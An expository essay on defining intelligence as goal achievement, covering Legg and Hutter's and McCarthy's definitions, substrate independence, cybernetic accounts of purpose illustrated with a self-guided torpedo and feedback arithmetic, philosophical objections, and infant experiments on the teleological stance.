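# Intelligence as goal optimisation by agents: substrate independence and the teleological stance

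## What it means to define intelligence by goals

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have never settled on one definition of intelligence, but by many of their definitions, a system is intelligent to the extent that it achieves goals. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) gave the best-known version in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." John McCarthy, who gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and wrote that it occurs in varying kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines. McCarthy's definition is older than Legg and Hutter's, since the 2007 text revises a version from 2000 that already contains it.

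Legg and Hutter arrived at their definition by comparing ten psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and keeping what recurred. Nearly all of these describe an individual dealing with a situation outside itself. Most mention success, profit or adaptation, words that make sense only if there is a goal. Many also stress learning, which implies that the individual could not fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter's definition does not mention reasoning, planning or language. They regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whichever ones a system has, including some that humans may lack. Their companion survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), contains about 70 definitions.

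### The terms, applied to a cat

One of Legg and Hutter's everyday examples of intelligence is a cat that has learnt to hide as soon as it hears the word "vet". The cat is an *agent*, a system that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them, and that an observer describes as pursuing a goal. Its *environment* is everything outside it that responds to its actions and supplies its observations, such as the owner, the carrier, the bed with a gap underneath and the clinic. A *goal* is a state, or a ranking of states, toward which behaviour tends. The cat's goal is to avoid being taken to the clinic.

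A *utility function* turns the ranking into numbers, higher for outcomes nearer the goal. For example, an undisturbed afternoon might score 1, ten minutes in the carrier before the owner gives up 0.3, and the clinic 0. The cat doesn't have to know these numbers, which are part of an observer's description of it. A *policy* is the rule that gives an action for each possible history. "Hide if someone has just said 'vet', otherwise carry on" is one policy, and "hide if the carrier has left the cupboard in the last hour" is another.

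*Optimisation* means bringing about outcomes that rank higher by some goal than those chance would produce. Suppose a cat that ignored the word would happen to be out of reach one time in ten when its owner came looking, but this cat is out of reach nine times in ten. The difference is optimisation, regardless of what goes on in the cat's head.

If the owner starts spelling the word out, a cat with a fixed rule will end up in the carrier, while a cat that learns the new sign will keep escaping. By Legg and Hutter's definition, the adaptable cat is more intelligent, even if both did equally well before the change. They give a similar example from chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

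This definition also distinguishes achieving goals from succeeding by luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. A player who says "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player says yes, unaware that on this round the questioner will shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because intelligence depends on choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows.

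A cat may also escape because it is fast or has sharp claws, which nobody would call intelligence. McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" excludes these physical advantages. But the phrase refers to the system's internal procedures, and McCarthy admitted that researchers could not yet characterise in general which computational procedures to call intelligent. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by considering only how well the agent performs.

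Whether performance is enough is disputed. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers can achieve high skill at a given task through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, so a high score may hide a poor ability to generalise. It therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Legg and Hutter's view is closer to this than it seems, since they also wrote that an agent may handle a hard problem immediately because of experience, and that trying a vast number of solutions can eventually work without much intelligence. Testing an agent in many unfamiliar environments partly answers the objection, but leaves open how much prior training is fair.

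### Three separate claims

People who favour the goal definition often hold two further views. The first is *substrate independence*, the claim that a capacity depends on how a system is organised and not on its substrate, the physical material in which it runs, such as neurons or silicon chips. The second is that an observer may treat a system as pursuing a goal because doing so explains what the system does. Philosophers call such a way of explaining things a stance. The best-known example is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

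The definition does not imply substrate independence. Legg and Hutter wanted wording that was not limited to any kind of hardware, but leaving hardware out of a definition does not prove that every kind of hardware can satisfy it. If only living tissue could achieve goals across a wide range of environments, their definition would still hold, but substrate independence would be false. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) offers a separate argument. It starts from five established definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, and identifies four properties that would satisfy all five: motivation, the ability to predict the results of actions, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. It concludes that intelligence requires grounding, roughly a connection between a system's internal states and the world, but does not require a body.

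The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger comes close to holding a goal-based view while denying that computers can qualify. General intelligence, according to Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, depends crucially on an ability to set one's own goals. Organisms have that ability because they manufacture themselves. A cell makes the proteins and membranes of which it consists, and its primary goal is to go on doing so. An algorithm's goals always come from a programmer or designer. Jaeger's view is not purely goal-based, because it also requires common sense and coping with ambiguity, and Jaeger considers problem-solving alone too narrow a notion of intelligence. Jaeger attributes the difference between living and non-living matter to organisation rather than composition, so the objection is to the idea that a computer program could have the right organisation,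 not to silicon as such.

A definition of intelligence can also be substrate independent without referring to goals. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) proposes a definition for humans, machines and other organisms that is based on a property of analogy and abstracts away from "specific tasks, goals, or species". Someone who accepted it could agree with Legg and Hutter that intelligence doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, but disagree with them about what intelligence is.

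Taking the teleological stance towards a system does not commit anyone to a view about intelligence. We can say that a thermostat switches on the heating "once it finds the room too cold". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats that description as a workable model of the device that needs no evidence of an inner life, yet few people would call the thermostat intelligent. The description is also optional. In a 2016 essay summarised by Matuschak in *Rich Sutton*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton followed Dennett in arguing that whether a system has a goal depends on the relation between the system and its observer. A resident does best to think of the thermostat as trying to hold a temperature, while a technician repairing it does best to think about its mechanism.

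Others hold that goals must be facts about the system itself. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, compared simulated organisms whose small neural networks had evolved in the same environment. In some networks signals ran only forward, from input to output, while in others the elements also constrained one another. Both types were equally fit. Albantakis argued that only the integrated type forms a causally autonomous entity, and that judging whether goals mean anything *for the system* requires looking at what it is rather than what it does. Someone who accepts this could still define intelligence as success at goals, but would deny that the forward-only organism has any. Since the two networks differ in wiring, rejecting the teleological stance on these grounds leaves open whether intelligence depends on material.

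The definition and the stance can be separated, but they interact, and Sutton accepts both. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he endorsed McCarthy's wording and said that without goals a thing is just a "behaving system". Combined with the 2016 essay, this makes a system's intelligence depend partly on who is describing it and for what purpose.

The goal we attribute to a system affects its score. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which behaviour is well explained as the pursuit of a given goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) consider a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese. The mouse's goal could be that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, and that it cannot be an objective measure of the system alone. Similarly, suppose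 the cat hides when its owner brings out the carrier to take it to a friend's garden. The cat succeeded if its goal was to avoid the carrier, but if its goal was to avoid the clinic, hiding achieved nothing because no clinic visit was planned.

Legg and Hutter avoid having to guess an agent's goal by stipulating it. In their framework, the environment sends the agent a reward signal, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. This works for a game or a computer simulation, where the experimenter decides what earns a reward. But nobody has specified a reward signal for a cat in a house, so anyone who wants to apply the definition to the cat must first say what its goal is.

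### Why not use IQ?

IQ tests work well for measuring human intelligence. Legg and Hutter call the standard ones among the most stable and reliable psychological tests, and good predictors of academic performance. But the tests become a problem when the test-taker is not a person.

An IQ score is a rank and has no meaning apart from the group being ranked. In its original form, a ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 12 ÷ 10 × 100 = 120. Modern tests place each person on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, commonly in the United States, a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 130 is two standard deviations above average. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points to the Flynn effect, the rise in average scores over the twentieth century, which Chen puts at 5 to 25 points per generation. Because of this rise, test developers have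 to recalculate the scale. After a rise of 15 points, the same answers that once earned a score of 100 earn about 85.

The reference group is a bigger problem for machines, because their abilities can differ by orders of magnitude and change with every advance in technology. This is why Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure. Infants, cats, and adults who cannot read or communicate with the tester get no score, but Chen notes that this cannot mean they have no intelligence.

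The questions also lose their meaning outside the population psychologists designed them for. Children who can repeat a long string of digits tend to do well at other intellectual tasks. McCarthy suggested this may be because the exercise reveals how much information a child can handle at once. Even a very limited computer can repeat the digits easily, but the correlation held among children, so the tester learns nothing about the computer's other abilities.

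How intelligent an animal appears can depend on which sense a test uses. Rats learn some kinds of relationship much more easily by smell than through other senses, so an experimenter who relies on sight may underrate them. Experimenters also cannot tell a rat what the task is, so they guide it with food. If the rat fails, it may have been unable to solve the problem, or it may never have found out what the problem was. Using one biological measure of success for all species does not help much either. Legg and Hutter remark that if the measure were number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

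Defining intelligence by goals is appealing mainly because it leaves the senses, the body and the task open. But someone must then decide which environments count and how much weight each gets, which Legg and Hutter do with a formal measure. Chen also wants a common measure, but prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. Still, "benefit" presupposes that some outcomes are better than others for the agent, so this definition comes close to assuming goals.

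### Intelligence and consciousness

Consciousness here means having experiences, such as the taste of coffee or the feeling of pain. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does not mention it. Both later wrote about consciousness with a group of philosophers and neuroscientists in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), which treats consciousness, a matter of being, as independent in principle of intelligence, a matter of doing. A system might solve complex problems in novel situations without any experience, and a simple organism might have vivid experiences but very limited cognitive abilities.

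Integrated information theory, a prominent theory of consciousness, separates consciousness from intelligence especially sharply. It ties experience to a system's internal causal structure, regardless of what the system does. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems that perform the same coin-counting task but have different causal structures. By the same reasoning, a digital computer might emulate every function of a conscious human and experience nothing, or nothing like what a human experiences. Someone who accepts this can still accept that computers could be intelligent, because the argument is about whether a computer can feel and doesn't address whether it can achieve goals.

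Some researchers think intelligence and awareness are more closely tied in living things. According to *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025), an organism that can simulate hypothetical futures needs some way of tagging its thoughts, so that imagining a predator does not make it flee. The paper links this tagging to awareness and concludes that, in organisms, awareness makes this kind of intelligence possible. It also holds that engineers can build arbitrarily intelligent systems that lack awareness, so the tie, if it exists, comes from how brains evolved.

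Chandaria and colleagues likewise see a correlation between intelligence and consciousness across the animal kingdom. The animals they are most confident are conscious, mammals and birds, are also among the most flexible in behaviour. They concede that this reasoning risks being circular, since people may judge an animal conscious partly because it seems clever, but they also cite other kinds of evidence, such as shared brain circuits and similar responses to anaesthesia. They think the correlation may not be accidental, because features that several theories associate with consciousness, such as a system's ability to monitor its own processing, would also help it cope with unfamiliar problems. On that view, intelligence can be evidence of consciousness, but not conclusive evidence.

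How far a system's abilities count as evidence of consciousness depends on the theory of consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues built an illustrative calculation that combines evidence about a system with degrees of confidence in five levels of description, from outward behaviour to the organism's relation with its surroundings. With equal confidence in each level, a fly scored 0.913 and a language model, on a generous reading of the evidence, scored 0.397. When they kept the evidence about what each can do the same but put 80 per cent of the weight on behaviour and computation, the fly fell to 0.841 and the language model rose to 0.793. These figures rest on stipulated assumptions and do not estimate how likely either is to be conscious.

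## The self-guided torpedo: can a machine have a purpose?

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a purpose in the same sense as a cat chasing a mouse. Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Wiener a mathematician and Bigelow an engineer. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their short essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces its central idea to American philosophers and psychologists who were discussing thermostats and engine governors in similar terms around 1916.

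### From behaviour to purpose

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. They deliberately ignored the object's material and inner workings when classifying its behaviour.

They first separated active from passive behaviour. An object behaves actively if it supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, because it controls energy that stays outside it. A torpedo is active because it carries its own fuel.

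"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. For the torpedo, that condition is contact with a ship. The paper acknowledges that "may be interpreted" is vague, but it rejects the view that every machine is purposeful. Designers build a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock serves a purpose and moves in an orderly way, but not towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose too, but someone can also fire it at random. In the torpedo, by contrast, reaching a goal is part of how the machine itself works. Engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for machines like this.

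Some purposeful behaviour uses no further signals from the goal once it has begun. A snake's strike at a frog, for example, is probably too fast for the snake to adjust it by sight. The torpedo, however, keeps using signals from the ship to correct its course. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by this kind of feedback.

The last division concerns prediction. A bloodhound follows a trail, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which is a first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee both the target's path and the stone's. The essay suggests that a rat or a dog probably cannot manage the third or fourth order, while humans may be capable of quite high ones. These orders form a rough scale of ability, though the essay presents them as a scale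 of behaviour and does not mention intelligence.

Every step of the classification applies to both machines and organisms. The differences are internal, with machines made mostly of metal and organisms mostly of proteins. Nahas quotes a 1945 paper in which Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote that different physical structures can produce the same output from the same input. This is substrate independence, but only for behaviour. Rosenblueth and Wiener still thought that a system's internal organisation limits what it can do, and they expected a robot built with 1943 technology to have only rudimentary learning and memory.

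### How feedback works

In negative feedback, a system measures how far it is from its goal and acts to reduce the difference. Suppose a ship lies 40 degrees to the right of a torpedo's heading. Every second, the torpedo measures this error and turns towards the ship by half of it. The error falls to 20 degrees, then 10, 5 and 2.5. If a current then pushes the torpedo 12 degrees further off course, the error rises to 14.5 degrees, and the same rule reduces it to 7.25 and then to about 3.6.

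More generally, if the torpedo turns by *k* times the error, the new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. The error shrinks if *k* lies between 0 and 2. A minus sign in the table means the ship is now on the torpedo's left.

| Second | Error when *k* = 0.5 | Error when *k* = 1.5 | Error when *k* = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40° | 40° | 40° |
| 1 | 20° | −20° | −48° |
| 2 | 10° | 10° | 57.6° |
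| 3 | 5° | −5° | −69.1° |
| 4 | 2.5° | 2.5° | 82.9° |

With *k* = 1.5 the torpedo swings from side to side, but the swings shrink until it settles on course. With *k* = 2.2 each swing is wider than the last. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-seeking machine that misses its target in this way. If *k* is negative, the torpedo turns away from the ship and the error grows without any swinging. Engineers call this positive feedback, and it also produces the howl when a microphone is too near its loudspeaker.

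Prediction helps when the ship is moving. If the ship's motion adds 3 degrees to the error every second, the torpedo with *k* = 0.5 settles at an error of 6 degrees, where each 3-degree turn only cancels the ship's motion. A torpedo that predicted this motion and added 3 degrees to every turn would bring the error down to zero.

Over-correction also occurs in people. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, may have no obvious difficulty at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to their mouth, the hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. According to Nahas, Wiener had asked Rosenblueth whether any illness produced such swings, and Rosenblueth immediately named this one, purpose tremor. The 1943 essay suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. That suggestion is the essay's best support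 for comparing machines with organisms, because it gave neurophysiologists a specific hypothesis to investigate.

### Goals without causes from the future

Teleology, or explanation by goals, had a bad reputation in science in 1943, chiefly because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects. If a torpedo turns right at 11.58 because it will hit a ship at noon, the collision appears to cause the turn. With feedback, the torpedo turns because it is off course at 11.58, so no later cause is needed. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains this with a toilet cistern. When the water level drops, a float drops with it and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes. Each cause acts in the present, but the causes form a loop because the float both affects the water level and responds to it.

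The torpedo may also miss. Tugby points out in *Teleology* that this kind of explanation does not imply that the outcome ever happens. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. If the torpedo runs out of fuel halfway, no collision occurs that could have caused its turns, but we can still explain the turns by its goal.

The 1943 essay made the point less clearly, stating that purposefulness is entirely independent of causality. Nahas finds this odd and thinks the most likely reading is that causes belonged to the study of a system's internal workings and purposes to the study of its behaviour. On any reading, a torpedo can be fully deterministic and still have a purpose in the essay's sense.

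### Weighted wheels and missing pins

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the essay's definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) noted that even a motionless object would exhibit "behaviour" if the things around it moved. Nahas reports two more of Taylor's cases. Under the definitions, a roulette wheel acquires a purpose when a weight is added to it, because it now tends towards a particular final position. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January also acquires one, because it has reached a definite relation to an event.

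Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the essay. According to Nahas, they did revise the classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with the weighted wheel and the compass needle as examples. They also insisted that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act, without studying the structure of whatever performs it. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis whether a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls was steering. It would probably make very little difference to our analysis of the chase itself. But their revised classification counts a compass needle's behaviour as purposeful, and Taylor was objecting largely to that kind of result.

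A second difficulty with defining a goal as a relation to another object is that the object may not exist. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry noted in 1918 that someone can hunt for a pin when there is no pin to find. Israel Scheffler raised this problem of the missing goal-object against the cybernetic account in 1959. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) describes a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. The stream cannot be sending the salmon any signals, yet the salmon's goal is surely to reach it.

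One answer is to define the goal by what the system would do if the object were there. Perry compared the search for the pin to a key that would fit a certain lock if the lock existed. Okasha thinks such hypothetical behaviour may help, but prefers to look inside the system for a state that represents the goal. The system could compare this state with its actual situation and act to reduce the difference. This account would apply to both the salmon and a torpedo searching an empty sea, but it gives up the rule that purpose must be identified from behaviour alone.

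### The marble in the bowl

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, tried to keep to observable behaviour by asking how a system would respond in other circumstances. On Nagel's account, a goal-directed system shows *plasticity*, meaning it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and *persistence*, meaning it adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 per cent. When we drink or sweat, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it.

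The torpedo passes both tests. Taylor's stopped clock fails, because its hands do not return to midnight if someone moves them. But a marble in a bowl also passes, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there after a push, and hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

Nagel therefore added that certain variables in the system must be independent of one another. Until an engineer connects a steam engine to its governor, the device that regulates its speed, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the governor's arms. In the bowl, by contrast, the laws of physics alone seem to determine how strongly gravity pulls the marble back from any given position.

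In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tested several versions of this condition and rejected all of them. One version requires two independent variables, but a pendulum hanging from a rubber band that stretches with the temperature has them. Another requires two independent forces that restore the system, but a steel pendulum above a magnet meets that requirement. Nagel's later version requires a balance of forces that the system's own structure brings about. But a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl also depends on structure, since the marble no longer returns if someone shatters the bowl.

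Bedau concluded that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom has no value for anyone, not because it is too simple. The same motion, with the same physics, would serve a goal if it happened in an organ that kept an animal upright. By this standard a torpedo is goal-directed, because it benefits the people who use it. But then we cannot tell whether a system is goal-directed from its physics and behaviour alone, because we also need to know what is good for whom.

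Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, does count the marble as an optimising system. Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere within a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite disturbances. A ball in a valley fits this definition, but a group of moving billiard balls does not, because shifting one of them will probably change where they all come to rest.

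Flint gives the example of a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, *x*, and repeatedly adjusts it to make (*x*² − 2)² smaller. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the program still arrives at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that.

Flint then compares how *robust* optimising systems are. A ball rolling into a valley will still reach the bottom if it is pushed, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint also compares systems by *retargetability*. A tiny change to the robot's memory could give it a different destination for the ball, but a tiny change to the valley generally won't redirect the ball. A torpedo resembles the robot in both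 respects. It can reach the ship despite currents and evasive turns, and a small adjustment to its seeker might send it after another kind of ship. A little damage to the seeker can also end the pursuit, a fragility Flint expects in systems with a separate steering part.

Flint's approach can accommodate the marble as a very weak optimising system, because it treats optimisation as a matter of degree. But a tree is also an optimising system, since it keeps growing towards its full size after losing branches, so being one is not enough for intelligence. Flint's definition does not require the torpedo to learn, and Legg and Hutter's definition would give it a low score because it achieves one goal in one kind of environment.

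Okasha doubts that such definitions pick out a real category in nature. We learn nothing about how a tadpole becomes a frog by studying how a salmon finds its stream, and people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none. This doubt is a serious problem for anyone who thinks goal-directed systems share an underlying nature, but it matters less if we say a torpedo seeks a ship only because that description predicts its course.

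### Whose goal is it?

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that the torpedo has a goal, because the navy wants to sink the ship and the torpedo is only its instrument. Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished the purpose a maker or user gives to a knife from the purposes an organism has through its own activity. Nahas reports that Hans Jonas accused cybernetics of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out.

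Jonas's successors include the enactivists, who hold that minds arise from the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. Barandiaran and Rama set out the modern version of the argument in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. An organism must keep using energy to rebuild itself, or it will fall apart. Some things are therefore good or bad for the organism whatever an observer thinks. The heart's function is to pump blood because the other organs need that blood to maintain themselves, and the heart in turn needs those organs. None of this is true of a torpedo, which would last longest if it stayed in its rack and is destroyed when it hits its target.

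Much animal behaviour has little to do with immediate survival, so Barandiaran and Rama extend the argument to habits. Practising a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. They write that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But a network of interdependent habits has its own conditions for survival, and an action can fail by those standards.

Barandiaran and Rama set three conditions for genuine goal-directed behaviour. The system must initiate an action in relation to a goal. While acting, it must compensate for disturbances or switch strategies. And it must end the action sensibly, by registering success and moving on, persisting after failure, or coherently giving up. Our torpedo clearly compensates for disturbances, but a crew launches it, and it cannot register a hit and turn to something else. A drone might do better if it chose when to set off, tried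 a second route when the first was blocked, and turned back when its battery ran low. Barandiaran and Rama could still object that the drone's goals do not belong to an organisation that maintains itself. This requirement does more than the three conditions to exclude present-day machines. Like Jaeger's objection to intelligent computer programs, it concerns organisation and not material, so a machine that really did maintain itself might meet it.

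The main reply is that where a goal came from is a separate question from how well a system pursues it. If a navy orders two torpedoes from the same factory for the same purpose, and only one has a working seeker, only that one will follow a ship when it turns. The makers' purpose cannot explain the difference, because it is the same for both. The clock in the 1943 essay is a similar case, since its makers had a purpose but its movement has none. Nagel, too, wanted an account that would apply "irrespective of whether the goal is pursued by purposive human agents" (quoted in Okasha) or by inanimate systems. People also pursue goals that others give them, as when a courier finds a brilliant route to an address that someone else chose.

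This reply is enough for a definition of intelligence as success at goals, but it does not show that anything matters to the torpedo, nor does it make the origin of goals irrelevant. Suppose a wiring fault makes the torpedo circle back and home in on the submarine that fired it. Judged by its behaviour alone, it is pursuing the submarine very well, even though it has failed completely at the navy's goal. Bedau raises the same difficulty, pointing out that on a purely behavioural account a defective system simply has a different goal. As with the cat and the carrier, whether the torpedo succeeds depends on the goal we choose. We can usually ask a machine's makers or users what its goal is, but there is nobody to ask about a wild animal, and its need to maintain itself is one of the few things that could settle what its goal is.

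## Infants watching a moving circle: the teleological stance

People start ascribing goals to things before they can talk, whether or not those things really have goals. In the 1990s, psychologists found that one-year-old infants ascribe goals even to a plain circle moving on a screen. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, who led much of this work, explained the finding by what they call the *teleological stance*. An observer who takes this stance explains behaviour by the goal it efficiently reaches under the circumstances, without ascribing beliefs or desires.

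### The circle and the barrier

The first experiment, by Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), used habituation, a standard method for studying infants. The experimenter shows an infant one event repeatedly until the infant gets bored and looks away sooner, then shows a different event. If the infant looks at the new event for a long time, the event was probably unexpected.

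In the film, a rectangle stood between a small circle and a large one. The small circle repeatedly jumped over the rectangle and touched the large circle. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely adds that adults who saw this immediately described it as an efficient way of reaching the large circle.

The researchers then removed the rectangle and showed the infants two new films. In one, the small circle made the same jump as before, now over empty space, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked significantly longer at the old jump, and the straight path did not revive their interest. If they had noticed only how the circle moved, they should have looked longer at the straight path, because that movement was new.

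A control group saw the same habituation film, except that the rectangle stood behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing, and the circle still jumped. These infants looked equally long at both test films. A general liking for jumps cannot explain the first group's behaviour, because both groups saw the same jump in the test.

Csibra (2003) reviews this experiment and a follow-up in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, and reports the effect at nine months as well as twelve. The researchers also tested six-month-olds, but Csibra claims the effect only for the older groups.

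Infants seem to judge human hands in the same way. In an experiment by Woodward and Sommerville that Csibra describes, twelve-month-olds watched a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out the toy inside. The experimenters then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand went to the old box, which now held the other toy, suggesting that they expected the hand to go to the original toy. They formed no such expectation when the toys had been in front of the boxes all along, so that opening a box did not help the hand get a toy.

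### Does the circle have to seem alive?

The circle in the 1995 film had no face or limbs, but it started moving by itself. David Premack had proposed in 1990 that infants treat anything that appears to propel itself as having intentions. If he was right, the infants might have taken the circle for a kind of animal and reasoned about it as one.

Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999), in *Goal attribution without agency cues*, tested this by removing the signs of self-propulsion and animacy from the films, leaving only the information needed to judge whether the circle's approach was efficient. Nine- and twelve-month-olds still expected the efficient path. The researchers concluded that infants' early reasoning about behaviour rests on a principle of efficiency, which infants apply to anything whose behaviour fits, without first having to classify it as a person or an animal.

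Efficient movement can be enough for infants to attribute a goal to a shape, but self-propulsion makes them more likely to do so. Csibra reports that twelve-month-olds ascribe goals more readily to shapes that start moving by themselves than to shapes that another object launches. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of research on how people see life and minds in moving figures, reports that infants only a few days old prefer to look at shapes that move by themselves or change speed.

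This does not settle where the principle comes from. Infants might first learn the patterns of human action and then recognise them in circles, but Csibra thinks they can interpret efficient movement as goal-directed without much experience of people. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* measured how far infants' pupils widened as they watched scenes of feeding, and found that they were sensitive to irrational actions only when the scenes included a barrier. The paper leaves open whether this sensitivity is innate, since even a four-month-old has watched many people do things efficiently.

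### Working out the missing part

In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), Gergely and Csibra propose that an observer relates an action, a goal state and the constraints of the situation by assuming that the action achieves the goal by the most efficient means available. They call this assumption the principle of rational action, where "rational" means only "efficient". An observer who knows any two of the three elements can infer the third.

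The 1995 experiment tests whether infants can infer an action from a goal and the surroundings. The infants knew that the goal was contact with the large circle, and they could see that nothing now blocked the way. They expected the moving circle to take the most efficient path, a straight line.

Csibra describes a film used to test whether infants infer goals. A large ball follows a small one, which slips through a narrow gap between two barriers. The large ball is too big for the gap and goes round. Both then leave the screen. The detour makes sense if the large ball is trying to catch the small one, but the infants never saw a catch. When the experimenters widened the gap, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour than if it went through. A different group saw what happened beyond the edge of the screen, where the small ball stopped. These infants looked longer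 if the large ball went past it than if it stopped alongside. Csibra reports that Wagner and Carey replicated the result. Their paper, *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, concludes that infants can work out the rational ending of such an event.

The last thing infants infer is a constraint. Infants saw a ball jump on its way to another ball, while a screen hid the space beneath the jump. When the experimenters removed the screen, twelve-month-olds looked longer at an empty space than at an obstacle. An empty space is physically possible, but it leaves the jump without a reason. Adults make the same inference when they see someone twist a corkscrew into a bottle and assume it has a cork.

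These inferences have limits. Eighteen-month-olds who watch an adult try and fail to do something with a new object often perform the action the adult was attempting, but twelve-month-olds do not. Csibra suggests that this task is harder because the child has to replace the real outcome with an imagined one.

### Goals without beliefs

The title of the 1995 paper refers to Dennett's intentional stance, which ascribes beliefs and desires. Gergely and Csibra later made a weaker claim. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) explains the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" makes sense of the crossing by naming an outcome that follows it, while "It wanted to be on the other side" names an earlier mental state that helped cause it.

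To give the second kind of explanation, an observer must first find the outcome that makes sense of the behaviour, then attribute to the chicken a desire for that outcome and beliefs about the relevant facts about the road. When those beliefs are true, this extra step doesn't change the observer's predictions. With or without it, an observer expects the small circle to go straight once the barrier has gone.

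The teleological stance and an explanation based on beliefs can give different results when a belief is false. Suppose the circle jumps over empty space because it thinks the barrier is still there. An observer who ascribes beliefs can explain the jump, but one who uses only the goal and the real surroundings has to call it inefficient. Pretending causes a similar problem. Csibra and Gergely therefore think that children start with the teleological stance and later extend it to beliefs and desires. They compare this to how mathematicians extended the real numbers to the complex numbers so that every real number would have a square root.

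Csibra and Gergely admit that the infant data cannot rule out mental attribution, since a one-year-old might well think that the circle *wants* to reach its neighbour. But they saw that autistic children could help test whether ascribing goals and ascribing mental states are separate abilities. Autistic children often have difficulty with tasks that require ascribing beliefs, so they should also have difficulty ascribing goals if both depend on the same ability. Csibra and Gergely predicted that autistic children would not have this difficulty with goals. By 2003 Csibra could cite two studies in which autistic people ascribed goals to animated shapes in the same way as typical children. This supports their view that the abilities are separable, although it is not direct evidence about infants.

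Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, had already attacked the earlier, stronger claim. They accepted that infants ascribed a goal to the circle, but thought that neither belief nor rationality was involved. Taking the shortest path shows only that something can control its movements. They also asked how infants would interpret a ball that jumped higher than necessary, or a little man who reached his target walking backwards. If something must be rational to have intentions, then nothing irrational can have intentions, which is absurd.

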